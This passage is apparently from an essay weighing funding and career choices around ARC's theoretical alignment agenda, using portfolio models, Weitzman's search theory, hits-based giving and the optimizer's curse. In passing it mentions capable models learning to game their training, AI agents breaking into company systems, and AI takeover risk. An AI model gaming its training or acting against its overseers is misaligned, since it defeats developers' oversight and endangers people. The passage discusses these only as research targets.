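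The count of five full-time researchers at ARC in September 2026 also leaves out some of the people who work on its research. ARC credits one piece of research to a mix of staff, visitors and collaborators, and names six of them. Even so, both counts suggest that interpretability and evaluation each have at least ten times as many people working on them as ARC's agenda does.

Budgets are harder to compare. Intellispect's *Alignment Research Center*, which draws on tax filings, lists eight employees and $1.4 million in expenses for 2022, when ARC still included the group that became METR. Grantable's *Alignment Research Center* lists assets of $3.7 million in the 2024 filing, half the previous year's total, and a single grant of about $4.5 million. Kindora's *Alignment Research Center* lists what appears to be the same grant under 2025 and says it funded METR's spin-off. Counting that grant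 as research spending would make ARC's research budget look much larger than it is.

None of these records give ARC's current running costs. In 2022 it spent about $175,000 per employee. METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, or roughly $265,000 for each of the 31 people in the 2025 count. At those rates, ARC's six staff would cost between $1 million and $1.6 million a year, though the total would be higher if ARC has a few well-paid researchers or uses a lot of computing power. By comparison, FAR.AI, which does mainly empirical work, obtained commitments of more than $30 million during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

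Totals for whole agendas are even less reliable. Manifund warns in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) that many of its figures are best guesses and that some money may appear in more than one row.

Even with more accurate numbers, how neglected ARC's problem is depends on which researchers count as working on it. If the 100–200 people who reverse-engineer networks are working on the same problem, it is not especially neglected. If ARC's problem is finding explanations that an algorithm can use and no person needs to read, perhaps ten people work on it. The narrower description fits ARC's methods better, but a breakthrough in reverse engineering could still make some of ARC's work unnecessary.

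### Reasons for the neglect

Neglect can be a reason to join an approach even when it is also evidence that the approach is poor, since informed people may have avoided it for that reason. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of all approaches are good, and that 10% of the good ones and 30% of the poor ones attract very few researchers. An approach with very few researchers then has a 25% chance of being good, compared with about 56% for a popular one. If a good approach with five researchers offers a newcomer 20 times as much as a good approach with a hundred, the neglected approach still has the higher expected value, but by a factor of about nine.

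Few alignment researchers work on ARC's agenda. How much this counts against the agenda depends on how many people have examined it and rejected it. Matolcsi did, though he never fully understood the plan. Most alignment researchers know much less about it than he does, so their absence is weak evidence about its quality. They also don't seem to avoid ambitious projects in general, since many of them still reverse-engineer neural networks.

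A shortage of suitable people more plausibly explains much of the neglect, since the work requires strong mathematical skills and an interest in neural networks.

Academic incentives could also keep people away, since a student who spends three years on a theory that fails may have little to publish. But the survey doesn't show a lower publication rate. It lists five papers from at most ten workers, or at least one paper for every two, while the 33 papers on reverse engineering amount to at most one for every three. The comparison is rough, because the survey lists only selected papers and people who expected to publish nothing may never have entered the field.

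ARC could get better evidence by asking people who turned down or left a job there what chance of success they gave the agenda. If most of those with the right skills had studied it closely and put the chance near zero, the neglect would be deserved. ARC's next hiring round will show whether it can fill its posts. If outsiders in its public contest quickly improved on ARC's own estimators, that would show that the technical skills are more common than ARC's size suggests. If incentives were the main obstacle, researchers with permanent posts would take up the work more readily than students, and guaranteed funding for several years would attract more researchers.

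### Urgent problems and scarce talent

Christiano believes that the safety community undervalues this type of work, and that very few other options compete with working at ARC for the next few years. He was recruiting for ARC when he wrote this. But he asks only that the field put "a bit of effort" into the most promising routes to fundamentally new methods.

Others would rather put scarce talent into urgent problems, such as AI agents that break into companies' systems. The people studying random networks at ARC could perhaps help prevent such attacks instead. Christiano partly agrees, since he worries a lot about poor implementation of existing methods.

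The strength of this objection depends on what ARC's researchers would otherwise do. Other alignment research loses nothing when ARC employs a number theorist who would have stayed in number theory. But Christiano's experience would make him valuable almost anywhere in the field, so his absence may well be the largest loss to other alignment research, although he is only one of ARC's five researchers.

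### Approaches that fail together

The purpose of pursuing several approaches is to raise the chance that at least one works. A simple model illustrates how that chance depends on how correlated their failures are.

Suppose the field has two empirical approaches, and there is a 25% chance that both fail because an assumption they share is false. If the assumption is true, each has an 80% chance of working, independently of the other, so there is a 4% chance that both fail. The overall chance that at least one works is then 75% × 96% = 72%.

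The field can now add either a third approach like the first two or an independent long shot with a 10% chance of success. The third approach raises the overall chance of success to 75% × 99.2% = 74.4%, a gain of 2.4 points. The long shot succeeds in a tenth of the 28% of cases where the first two fail, a gain of 2.8 points. The third approach adds less, even though it would work 60% of the time alone, because in nearly all of those cases at least one of the first two would also work.

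The comparison changes without the shared breakdown:

| Assumption | At least one of two works | A third adds | The long shot adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% shared breakdown, otherwise each works 80% of the time | 72% | 2.4 points | 2.8 points |
| No shared breakdown, each works 80% of the time | 96% | 3.2 points | 0.4 points |
| No shared breakdown, each works 60% of the time | 84% | 9.6 points | 1.6 points |

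Each approach's own chance of success is 60% in both the first and last rows, so the difference between the two rows comes only from the correlation. The correlation makes a third approach much less useful and the long shot more useful.

The long shot's lead in the first row is fragile. The long shot needs an 8.6% chance of success to match the third approach. That threshold rises to 11% if the chance of a shared breakdown is 20%, and falls to about 7% if it is 30%. Those two breakdown chances span Christiano's range, so with his 10% estimate for ARC, the two options are close to a tie. With Matolcsi's estimate of about 0%, the long shot would have little or no value.

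The long shot must also be able to succeed when the other approaches have failed, and ARC's programme isn't fully independent of them. Suppose its chance of success is 10% in futures without a shared breakdown but only 4% in futures with one, perhaps because dangerous AI would then arrive before the research was ready. It would add 1.3 percentage points, about half as much as the third approach.

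The field could also work on the shared weakness directly. Cutting the chance of a shared breakdown from 25% to 22% would add 2.9 points, slightly more than the long shot. Research that shows whether capable models learn to game their training, however developers set it up, might help. By contrast, adding more approaches that rely on the same assumption could not raise the total above 75%.

Christiano admits that ARC is a gamble, but argues that if every safety project with similar resources were equally promising, some would succeed and greatly reduce the risk. Ten independent projects with a 10% chance each would have a 65% chance of at least one success. But the projects would not be independent if they all needed trained networks to contain structure that someone can find. To diversify, the field should prefer long shots that rest on different assumptions.

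In this model, each approach is either a complete success or useless. In practice, methods can support each other, as detection and better training do, so two approaches can be worth more together than you would expect from their separate chances of success. The model also leaves out how many people each approach needs. If the third approach needed fifty people and the long shot five, the long shot would add more than ten times as much per person.

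### The order in which to try things

It can also make sense to try a long shot early even when its expected value is lower than the alternative's. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined a searcher facing closed boxes, each with an uncertain prize and a known cost of opening. The searcher opens them one at a time and keeps only the best prize found.

Weitzman proved that the best strategy gives each box a score, which he called its reservation price. This is the size of prize in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between stopping and opening the box. The searcher opens boxes in order from highest score to lowest, and stops when the best prize so far exceeds the score of every box left. A box that costs c to open, and holds a prize R with probability p and nothing otherwise, has a score of R − c/p.

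In an invented example, a long shot costs 10 and has a 10% chance of a prize of 200, while a safer project costs 5 and has a 90% chance of a prize of 50. On its own, the safer project is worth 90% × 50 − 5 = 40, and the long shot is worth 10% × 200 − 10 = 10. But the long shot's score is 200 − 10/10% = 100, while the safer project's is 50 − 5/90%, or about 44, so the searcher should try the long shot first.

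Working through both orders confirms this:

- If the long shot comes first, it costs 10 and wins 200 a tenth of the time, which ends the search. Otherwise the searcher goes on to the safer project, worth 40. The total is −10 + 20 + 90% × 40 = 46.
- If the safer project comes first, it costs 5. A searcher who wins 50 should still try the long shot, because that gives −10 + 10% × 200 + 90% × 50 = 55. After a failure, the long shot is worth 10. The total is −5 + 90% × 55 + 10% × 10 = 45.5.

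A searcher who starts with the safer project will try the long shot whatever the first result is, so that result doesn't help with the next decision. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, gives the same intuition for a similar case. A searcher who starts with the long shot can skip the safer project a tenth of the time. Skipping it saves its cost of 5, so the average saving is 0.5, which is the whole difference between the two orders.

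Several assumptions behind this result don't hold in alignment research, and some of these failures matter far more than half a point. Many teams work at once, so the field doesn't have to choose an order. If both projects in the example run in parallel, the total is 45.5 and the long shot's advantage from going first disappears. The result also assumes that the searcher collects nothing until the search ends. Weitzman recognised that it might be best to start with a cheap, low-risk project if it yields modest benefits along the way. Oversight and evaluation are projects of this sort, because they help protect people from models already in use.

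There may also be time to finish only one project, in which case the safer one wins by 40 to 10. Weitzman noted that the formula's discount for delay can also represent the chance of a catastrophe that ends the search and destroys the rewards. Suppose this chance is 10% a year, the safer project takes one year and the long shot takes two. The long shot's score falls from 100 to about 23 and the safer project's from 44 to 39, so the safer project now ranks first. People who expect dangerous AI very soon therefore have a good reason to reject the advice to try the long shot first, even if they accept everything else in the model.

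Other changes favour the long shot. Weitzman assumed that the searcher pays the whole cost at the start, whereas a funder can pay in stages. If the funder could tell in half of all cases, after paying half the cost, that the long shot was hopeless, its expected cost would fall from 10 to 7.5 and its score would rise to 125. Correlation could also help. Weitzman thought it plausible that a box whose prize is highly correlated with others should be opened earlier, because opening it gives information about the rest. If ARC found that it could explain small trained networks completely, or had good reason to think that nobody could, researchers working on ambitious interpretability would learn something about their own chances.

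An AI company can rely on an alignment method without finding out whether it will work on more capable models. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) studies a similar choice, in which a searcher may take one box without looking inside. Doing so saves the cost of inspection but risks a disappointing prize. The paper shows that this option may change both the order in which boxes are opened and the rule for when to stop searching. Weitzman's rule would be dangerous advice for a company that took the lack of a tested alternative as permission to go ahead.

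### A field, a funder and a researcher

The field can put some researchers on long shots without giving up much urgent work. Moving ten people to ARC's agenda would triple its research staff and take less than 2% of the 620 technical workers in the 2025 count. The portfolio model supports this move if ARC's chance of success is near 10% and largely independent of whether other agendas succeed. It doesn't support moving hundreds, because the agenda would soon stop being neglected, so each new researcher would add less, and ARC would struggle to train so many people.

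A funder should look at what others already support and fill the largest gap, which may mean giving nearly everything to one neglected agenda. Its own grants don't need to match the ideal mixture for the whole field. Funders who can't see each other's plans may all fill the same gap or all leave it to somebody else. They also need to find out whether an organisation is short of money, because a grant to ARC adds little if ARC can already pay for another researcher but can't find one.

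Individual researchers can't usefully divide themselves among five agendas. They have to choose one, and personal fit, meaning how much a particular person would achieve in a particular role, can easily outweigh the difference between two agendas. Suppose an average newcomer would lower takeover risk by 0.03 percentage points at ARC and by 0.02 in oversight. An engineer who was twice as productive as average in oversight but a tenth as productive at ARC would add 0.04 points in one place and 0.003 in the other. A mathematician who was average at ARC and half as productive in oversight would add 0.03 and 0.01. The two should make opposite choices even if they agree about every probability. (All of these figures are illustrative.)

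How much each of them would add also depends on who would otherwise get the job. If ARC had another applicant 90% as good, the mathematician would add only a tenth of the 0.03 points there, plus whatever the other applicant went on to do elsewhere. If ARC couldn't otherwise fill the post, the mathematician would add the full amount. Such a person could spend a few weeks on ARC's contest to find out how well the technical work suits them, although this wouldn't test whether they could decide what a mechanistic estimate should mean.

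## Funding work that will probably fail

ARC's director estimates a roughly 90% chance that ARC will miss its ambitious goals, so anyone who funds the research has to accept that it will probably fail. Some philanthropists take such risks deliberately, an approach called hits-based funding. They back many projects that will probably fail because they expect a few large successes to make up for the rest.

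### The argument for accepting failure

Karnofsky set out the approach in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he then helped to run. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *Hits-Based Giving* is the current version of the policy. Both compare two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Each prevents 500 deaths in expectation, so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the safe one.

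In 2016, Karnofsky was open to supporting work "more than 90% likely to fail" if its expected value was high enough. ARC is almost exactly at that 90% threshold. Coefficient Giving's current policy omits the phrase and is more cautious. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and it notes that failed bets can have real downsides. It therefore accepts that uncertainty can be a practical reason to choose a safer grant even when a riskier one has a higher estimated expected value.

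Both versions argue that philanthropists are well placed to take such risks. Governments must justify their spending to voters and companies must satisfy their shareholders, but a foundation can wait decades for a result that few people understand. Ideas with good evidence and obvious appeal usually have funding already, so the best remaining opportunities should look strange or uncertain. But some strange ideas lack funding because they are bad, and the rest of Karnofsky's essay is mostly about how to tell the difference.

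### Applying the principles to ARC

Karnofsky doesn't require strong evidence before making a grant. Gathering such evidence usually takes long, well-funded work, so a funder who insisted on it would mostly support ideas that others had already explored. Karnofsky's approach favours ARC, because nobody can test a method for explaining very large networks until it exists.

However, Coefficient Giving won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. Part of ARC's work meets this condition. A complete explanation of the small AlgoZoo networks would be a recognisable success, and Christiano has listed what the ambitious goals consist of. Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't meet the condition, because nobody has stated it as a precise conjecture. A funder applying this rule could justify paying for work on estimators and small networks more easily than for the whole pipeline.

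A hits-based funder can make a grant even when experts disagree about it. Karnofsky thinks the funder should learn enough about the issues to side with particular experts, though he would take it as a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with the funder. ARC has experienced supporters, but the estimates of its chances come from its current and former staff. A funder would learn more from complexity theorists or interpretability researchers who have studied the agenda and have no stake in it.

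The principle of deep understanding is the clearest reason for caution. Karnofsky argues that a funder who backs exciting projects on a superficial understanding will tend to pick up the ones that better-informed funders rejected for good reasons. The funder should either understand the work or trust someone who does. Even Matolcsi never fully understood ARC's plan. Christiano considers it much more concrete now, but a grant officer with a few weeks would still struggle to judge it independently. The officer would therefore have to trust someone who understands the plan, and the people who understand it best are the ones who would receive the grant.

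Funders can use track records to decide whom to trust. Coefficient Giving reports that past performance predicts future results, and Karnofsky would rather support strong leaders with few conditions than hire unremarkable people to carry out his own plan. Christiano's work at OpenAI and the growth of METR out of ARC are good evidence that he can choose important problems and build a team, but weaker evidence that he can find explanations of neural networks. ARC has changed its plan for finding them several times and has not yet explained a simple trained network.

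Karnofsky was also willing to fund friends and people in his own intellectual circle, because excluding them could rule out some of the best ideas. He asked staff to disclose such ties, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues who had no ties. These precautions matter for ARC because alignment theory is such a small field that most people qualified to assess ARC's work will know its researchers. Matolcsi's posts at least make the counterarguments easy to find.

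He also suggested looking at the best and worst plausible cases. In the best case, ARC's work greatly reduces takeover risk. In the worst case, its explanations help companies build more capable systems, and several talented people spend years away from urgent work. These harms are a reason to ask questions before making a grant, but they don't look large enough to rule one out.

Karnofsky's ideal grant goes to a person with an unusual approach that few others appreciate, on the recommendation of a trusted specialist who has good answers to every objection. ARC could fit this description very well, but so could a great many failed projects, including some with equally persuasive founders, so the fit alone shouldn't count for much in ARC's favour.

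### Evidence that the approach works

The best-known evidence comes from biology, where *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people rather than projects, for five years at a time, and tolerates early failure. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly fund defined projects for shorter periods, and a scientist whose project fails may find it hard to renew the grant.

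The economists compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career awards and relied on more conventional funding. They weighted the second group so that its members' earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI scientists. HHMI's support appeared to raise a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. One would expect more hits and more flops if the scientists were taking larger risks.

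HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, though, and its selectors may have spotted promise that publication records don't show. Its support was also generous, so some of the effect could come from the money. The study supports giving proven researchers several years of freedom, which is roughly what a general grant to ARC would do, but it can't show that a plan with a 10% chance of success is worth funding. The biologists could publish something useful even if their main idea failed, and writing a highly cited paper is much easier than finding a method for aligning superhuman AI.

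Nobody seems to have published a hit rate for Open Philanthropy's own grants. Coefficient Giving names three successes:

- It has funded David Baker's work on protein design since 2017, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
- It was the first major funder of the movement to relax American zoning laws, which has since won reforms in California and New York.
- It paid for campaigns that persuaded more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens.

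It also acknowledges disappointments. Its money has helped advance gene-drive technology against malaria, but the technology hasn't yet saved lives, and legislators never authorised most of the pandemic-preparedness funding that its grantees lobbied for. Selected successes and failures aren't enough to calculate a success rate, which would require data on every grant, its cost, and an estimate of what would have happened without it.

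Peter Hurford's *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed comparing large foundations that took big risks with aid agencies that preferred proven programmes. Judges would rank their grants without knowing who had made them. Hurford offered $2,000 for the work and found a volunteer, but gave up in August 2017 because too few foundations had public records, and most of those records began after 2000. He had worried that a hits-based funder who chose badly would in effect be giving at random. Such a funder would get the results of an average long shot, which may well be worse than those of the best proven charity. A funder of ARC therefore needs some reason to think its programme is better than the average long shot.

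Funders can also check whether their own forecasts come true. Javier Prieto's report for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate are our predictions?* (2022), covers 743 predictions that staff had made about grants and later scored. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, but too confident when staff felt very sure. Their average Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast and the result, was 0.217, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. Prieto cautioned that the person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and that the scored predictions were not a random sample.

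Most of those predictions were about things like whether a grantee would reach a milestone on time. They are little evidence of how often grants given a 10% chance of transforming a field succeed, and collecting better data would take a long time. Suppose a funder makes twenty independent grants, each with a true 10% chance of success. There is a 12% chance that all twenty fail. If the true chance were 2%, all twenty would fail 67% of the time. A long run of failures would therefore make a funder doubt its estimates, but wouldn't prove them wrong.

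### Famous successes

Supporters of hits-based funding often cite past successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that helped start the Green Revolution, which people commonly credit with saving about a billion lives. Katharine McCormick funded the research that led to the contraceptive pill when few others would.

These examples suffer from survivorship bias, because people remember the bets that succeeded and forget the rest. Suppose foundations made 2,000 long-shot grants, each with a 1 in 500 chance of a great success. We would expect about four famous successes. We would expect the same number from 200 grants of the same size with a 1 in 50 chance, at a tenth of the cost. We therefore can't work out the success rate from the famous successes alone.

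Karnofsky acknowledged the problem in a footnote, but replied that his examples didn't come from a huge number of possibilities, because each donor would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. This is a fair point about the number of donors, but each donor may have made many other grants that nobody remembers. The benefits of the Green Revolution could outweigh an enormous number of failures, which shows that hits can be big enough for the strategy to work, but we don't know how often a funder should expect one.

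### Who has paid for ARC and similar theory

Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022, saying that ARC develops alignment strategies that industry could adopt today and scale to future systems. In November it added $1.25 million over two years and gave a similar explanation. Its grants database still listed only these two grants to ARC in July 2025.

Both Open Philanthropy grants were for general support, at a time when ARC also housed the group that became METR, so they don't show how much of the money was meant for theory. In its stated reasons, Open Philanthropy emphasized practical techniques and didn't mention heuristic arguments or describe the work as a long shot. The grants are therefore weak evidence that Open Philanthropy, as a hits-based funder, endorses ARC's current plan.

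ARC's largest known individual donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. OpenBook, a site that tracks donations, records $2.18 million from him and $72,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, mostly in 2022. The site omits the $1.25 million grant, and its list may have other gaps. With that grant, ARC's recorded total is about $3.8 million, more than half of it from Tallinn. Depending this heavily on one person leaves ARC vulnerable if he withdraws his support, which may make a second large donor more valuable.

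Coefficient Giving has spent much more on technical safety elsewhere. It put about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. In 2025 it offered $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, according to Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a machine-written reference page. One area was estimating rare misbehaviour from a model's internals, which is close to ARC's low probability estimation. The call also invited new moonshots for aligning superintelligence. Researchers with ideas like ARC's could therefore apply without presenting their work as less risky than it was.

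Governments have started to fund theory too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from public bodies, companies and philanthropists. The total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, by the time AISI named the first 60 grants in early 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applicants competed for the grants, which ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

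AISI says that methods that work on today's models may not work on future ones, which is also why Christiano returned to ARC. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* adds that the organisers deliberately chose areas the safety community underrates. For instance, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford received a grant to develop a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so that researchers could better predict the result of a training run. Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI. In February 2026, Canada funded four more projects, which draw on game theory, statistics and physics, with up to $165,000 each for a year (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

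On UK AISI's project site, Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist who advises the project, gives a more specific reason for doing theoretical work. She argues that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution "must be robust to optimization pressure". ARC has the same worry about training but doesn't aim for proofs, so Lincoln's argument supports ARC's choice of problem more than its method.

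AISI runs its fund very differently from a hits-based foundation. Its staff scored applications partly on feasibility, and a board then moderated the experts' reviews. Karnofsky warned that compromises among many people tend to produce defensible decisions rather than extraordinary ones. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the fund also normally pays monthly in arrears against milestone reports. That protects taxpayers, but it suits a plan with predictable steps better than one that may have to change if a conjecture fails. A small organisation would also need savings to cover its costs before each payment.

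Some individual theorists have several years of support. *ALTER Israel 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, has funding until about the end of 2027, partly from AISI and ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues for outside work of this type, including conceptual and theoretical ideas that don't fit any company's plans, on the grounds that AI companies have no particular advantage in many useful kinds of research.

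This money makes it harder to argue that nobody else will fund alignment theory, but it may not last. AISI at first expected to invite new applications in summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme this year as unlikely. Christiano lists fundraising among the duties of ARC's new chief of staff, so he evidently expects ARC to need more money, but ARC hasn't published how much.

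### Pascal's mugging

Matolcsi wrote that raising his near-zero estimate out of caution would "Pascal-mug" him into working at ARC. The term refers to a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned into a dialogue in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger asks how unlikely Pascal thinks it is, then raises the promised reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. This always works because the mugger can name a larger reward more quickly than Pascal can justify a smaller probability. Anyone willing to make wild promises can therefore exploit a person who follows expected value strictly.

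A 10% chance is very different from a one-in-a-billion chance. If a funder backed seven independent projects with a 10% chance each, at least one would probably succeed. At one in a billion, it would take nearly 700 million such projects to reach even odds of a single success. People also have some experience with 10% chances, in medicine and business, and can learn whether they judge them well, but nobody can check whether a one-in-a-billion estimate should have been one in a trillion.

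ARC's case also differs from the mugging in the alternatives available. Pascal's alternative is to keep his wallet, and an enormous promised reward outweighs that. A researcher who leaves ARC can work on oversight or evaluation, which might prevent the same catastrophe. Raising the stakes makes all these options more valuable without changing their order. On the illustrative figures used earlier, ARC had to add 1.25 percentage points to the chance of success to match an invented rival project. Someone who put ARC's total chance at 1% could therefore justify leaving for the rival without treating that 1% as zero.

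Matolcsi should have raised his estimate a little because colleagues who knew the plan better than he did were more optimistic, even after he allowed for their having chosen to work on it. He is right that fear of sounding arrogant isn't evidence about neural networks, so it gave him no reason to add a few points.

A funder with no view of its own could average the experts' estimates. Suppose one expert gives the plan a 10% chance of success and another says "about zero", taken here as 0.1%. The ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric average of the odds, which some forecasters prefer, gives about 1%. The ordinary average is hardly affected by how pessimistic the second expert is, since it would still be about 5% if he had said one in a billion. The geometric average can be too sensitive to pessimism, since a single estimate of exactly zero would make the result zero whatever everyone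 else thought.

A literal zero is also hard to defend because no evidence could ever raise it. Updating multiplies the starting odds, and any multiple of zero is zero. Matolcsi's 0% is better read as "too small to affect my choice of job", since he has named a result that would give him hope for ARC's method.

Rounding a small chance of success to zero is harmless as a private shorthand, but could do harm if a whole field adopted it as a rule. Suppose twenty independent research programmes each had a 0.5% chance of success. If everybody rounded each chance to zero, the field would give up a 9.5% chance that at least one succeeded. Declining all twenty might still be right, but only after comparing that 9.5% with what they would cost.

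### Whether to follow expected value all the way down

Philosophers disagree about what to do when the probabilities are tiny. Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues for following expected value even then. One argument for this view uses a series of trades. Most people would accept a 1% relative reduction in their chance of success if the prize became ten times as good. After about 2,060 such trades, a certain prize has become a one-in-a-billion chance of an unimaginably large one. If every trade is an improvement, and a series of improvements is an improvement overall, the final gamble must be better than the original certain prize.

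Opponents find that conclusion absurd and reject one of the steps. The oldest proposal is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 has roughly that chance of dying within a day and doesn't worry about it. But any threshold looks arbitrary, and a tiny change in probability matters enormously if it crosses the threshold. The answer also depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as with the twenty programmes above. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory must accept some reckless gambles, pass up enormous gains to avoid tiny risks, or deny that "better than" is transitive.

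Funders don't need to resolve this to decide whether to support ARC. On Christiano's estimate, ARC's work over the next few years has about a 0.4% chance of preventing a takeover that would otherwise happen. Divided equally among five researchers, that is a 1 in 1,250 chance each, which is well above even Buffon's threshold. It would still be above the threshold if the estimate were several times too high. Accepting or rejecting fanaticism therefore doesn't settle whether to fund ARC or better oversight.

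### Estimates that are too good to be true

Overestimation is a more practical danger for a funder than fanaticism. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named one source of it. A funder who picks the project with the highest estimated value will tend to pick one whose value was overestimated, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. If three projects are all truly worth zero and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. With ten such projects, it will be about 1.5.

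The curse affects uncertain projects most, because a large error can lift a mediocre project to the top of the list. ARC's value is far harder to estimate than that of, say, a better monitoring tool. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that he is passing up many other options to lead it, so he presumably chose the one he rated highest. That selection alone could make his estimate too high, even if it is honest and careful.

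Karnofsky described a remedy in a 2011 essay for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, called *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally*. A funder should combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what it would have expected from a project of that type before looking at the details. If both the prior and the error follow a bell curve, the combined estimate is

adjusted value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), where w = (prior spread)² / ((prior spread)² + (error)²)

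A precise estimate has w close to 1 and needs little adjustment. If the estimate is mostly guesswork, w is close to 0 and the funder should stay near the prior.

For an illustration, suppose that alignment projects of ARC's size typically cut takeover risk by 0.05 percentage points, with a spread of 0.1. ARC's estimate is 0.4 points, and its error is 0.3. Then w = 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, and the adjusted value is 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.085 points. A rival oversight project has an estimate of only 0.15 points, but its error is 0.05. Its w is 0.8 and its adjusted value is 0.13 points. ARC looked more than twice as good before the adjustment and looks worse after it. (Only the 0.4 comes from Christiano.)

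This essay is in some tension with the one on hits. Under a bell curve with these values, a project worth 0.4 points turns up only about once in 4,300 attempts, whereas hits-based funding assumes that a few projects are far better than the rest. But allowing for hits helps ARC less than one might expect. Suppose that one project in fifty is worth 0.4 points and the others are worth 0.05. With an error of 0.3, an estimate of 0.4 is only about twice as likely to come from a hit as from an ordinary project. The chance that ARC is a hit therefore rises from 2% to about 4%, and its adjusted value is 0.064 points.

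One can object that Christiano's figure is a considered judgement, in which he may already have allowed for how rarely such plans work. If so, adjusting it in full would count the same doubt twice. The choice of prior is also contestable, because it depends on what a funder compares ARC with. The prior is modest if the comparison is with ordinary safety projects, but most of the probability belongs on no effect if it is with attempts to solve a famous open problem.

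The formula implies that a funder can address the problem by reducing the error before deciding. If an investigation halved the error on ARC's estimate to 0.15 and the estimate stayed at 0.4, w would rise to about 0.31 and the adjusted value to 0.16 points, again higher than the rival's. The investigation might instead lower the estimate. Paying two or three independent mathematicians to spend a month studying ARC's agenda would cost little compared with several years of its budget.

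## What slow progress says about the chance of success

To better estimate ARC's chances of success, a funder can start with its record. ARC has worked on its problem since 2021 and has published some of its expectations, so outsiders can compare them with what it later achieved.

### Forecasts and results from 2021 to 2025

ARC's 2021 report set out the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, and ARC is still looking for a solution. In November 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* whether a general framework could cover heuristic arguments. They also introduced cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits, which are networks of additions and multiplications. ARC later based its estimates for multilayer perceptrons on this technique.

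At around the same time, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three challenges:

- defining formally what an explanation is
- finding explanations specific enough to distinguish, for example, a real person in front of a camera from a hacked camera that shows one
- checking whether a particular output has the usual explanation

ARC expected "significant progress over the next six months" on defining explanations and checking them. It had no simple argument that anyone could find explanations efficiently, so it considered finding them the main technical risk. It planned to spend closer to 30% than 70% of its research on this problem, largely because the problem would be much easier to discuss once explanations were defined.

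ARC didn't specify what would count as significant progress, so nobody can score the forecast exactly. Its researchers may also have learned things in early 2023 that they never published. Even so, the forecast looks wrong about checking explanations. That work became mechanistic anomaly detection, which still had no precise conjecture when Winer described the agenda in 2026. The forecast did somewhat better on defining explanations. ARC's *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) followed up the 2022 paper. But by the time Matolcsi left in January 2025, ARC had postponed its search for a complete formal language.

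ARC also expected to define explanations before concentrating on finding them. It now concentrates on finding them but still has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

ARC's first empirical paper, also from 2024, tested ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs in small language models, and importance sampling beat the methods inspired by heuristic arguments. According to *Low Probability Estimation*, a summary of a talk by Hilton, his team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights and developed the matching sampling principle. In 2025, an ARC researcher wrote that its conceptual and theoretical progress was the fastest they had seen since 2022. This is an insider's opinion, but ARC did publish more concrete results over the following year.

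### An estimator for wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for estimating the average output of a given multilayer perceptron with random weights, over inputs that follow a bell curve. The algorithm uses the network's weights and never runs an input through it. Winer, in his account for the Alignment Research Center, counts this result among the "crown jewels" of the approach.

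The algorithm describes the activity in each layer by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The user chooses the highest order to track, K. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

1. Each layer first takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. The cumulants of a weighted sum follow exactly from the cumulants of its parts, so this step adds no new error.
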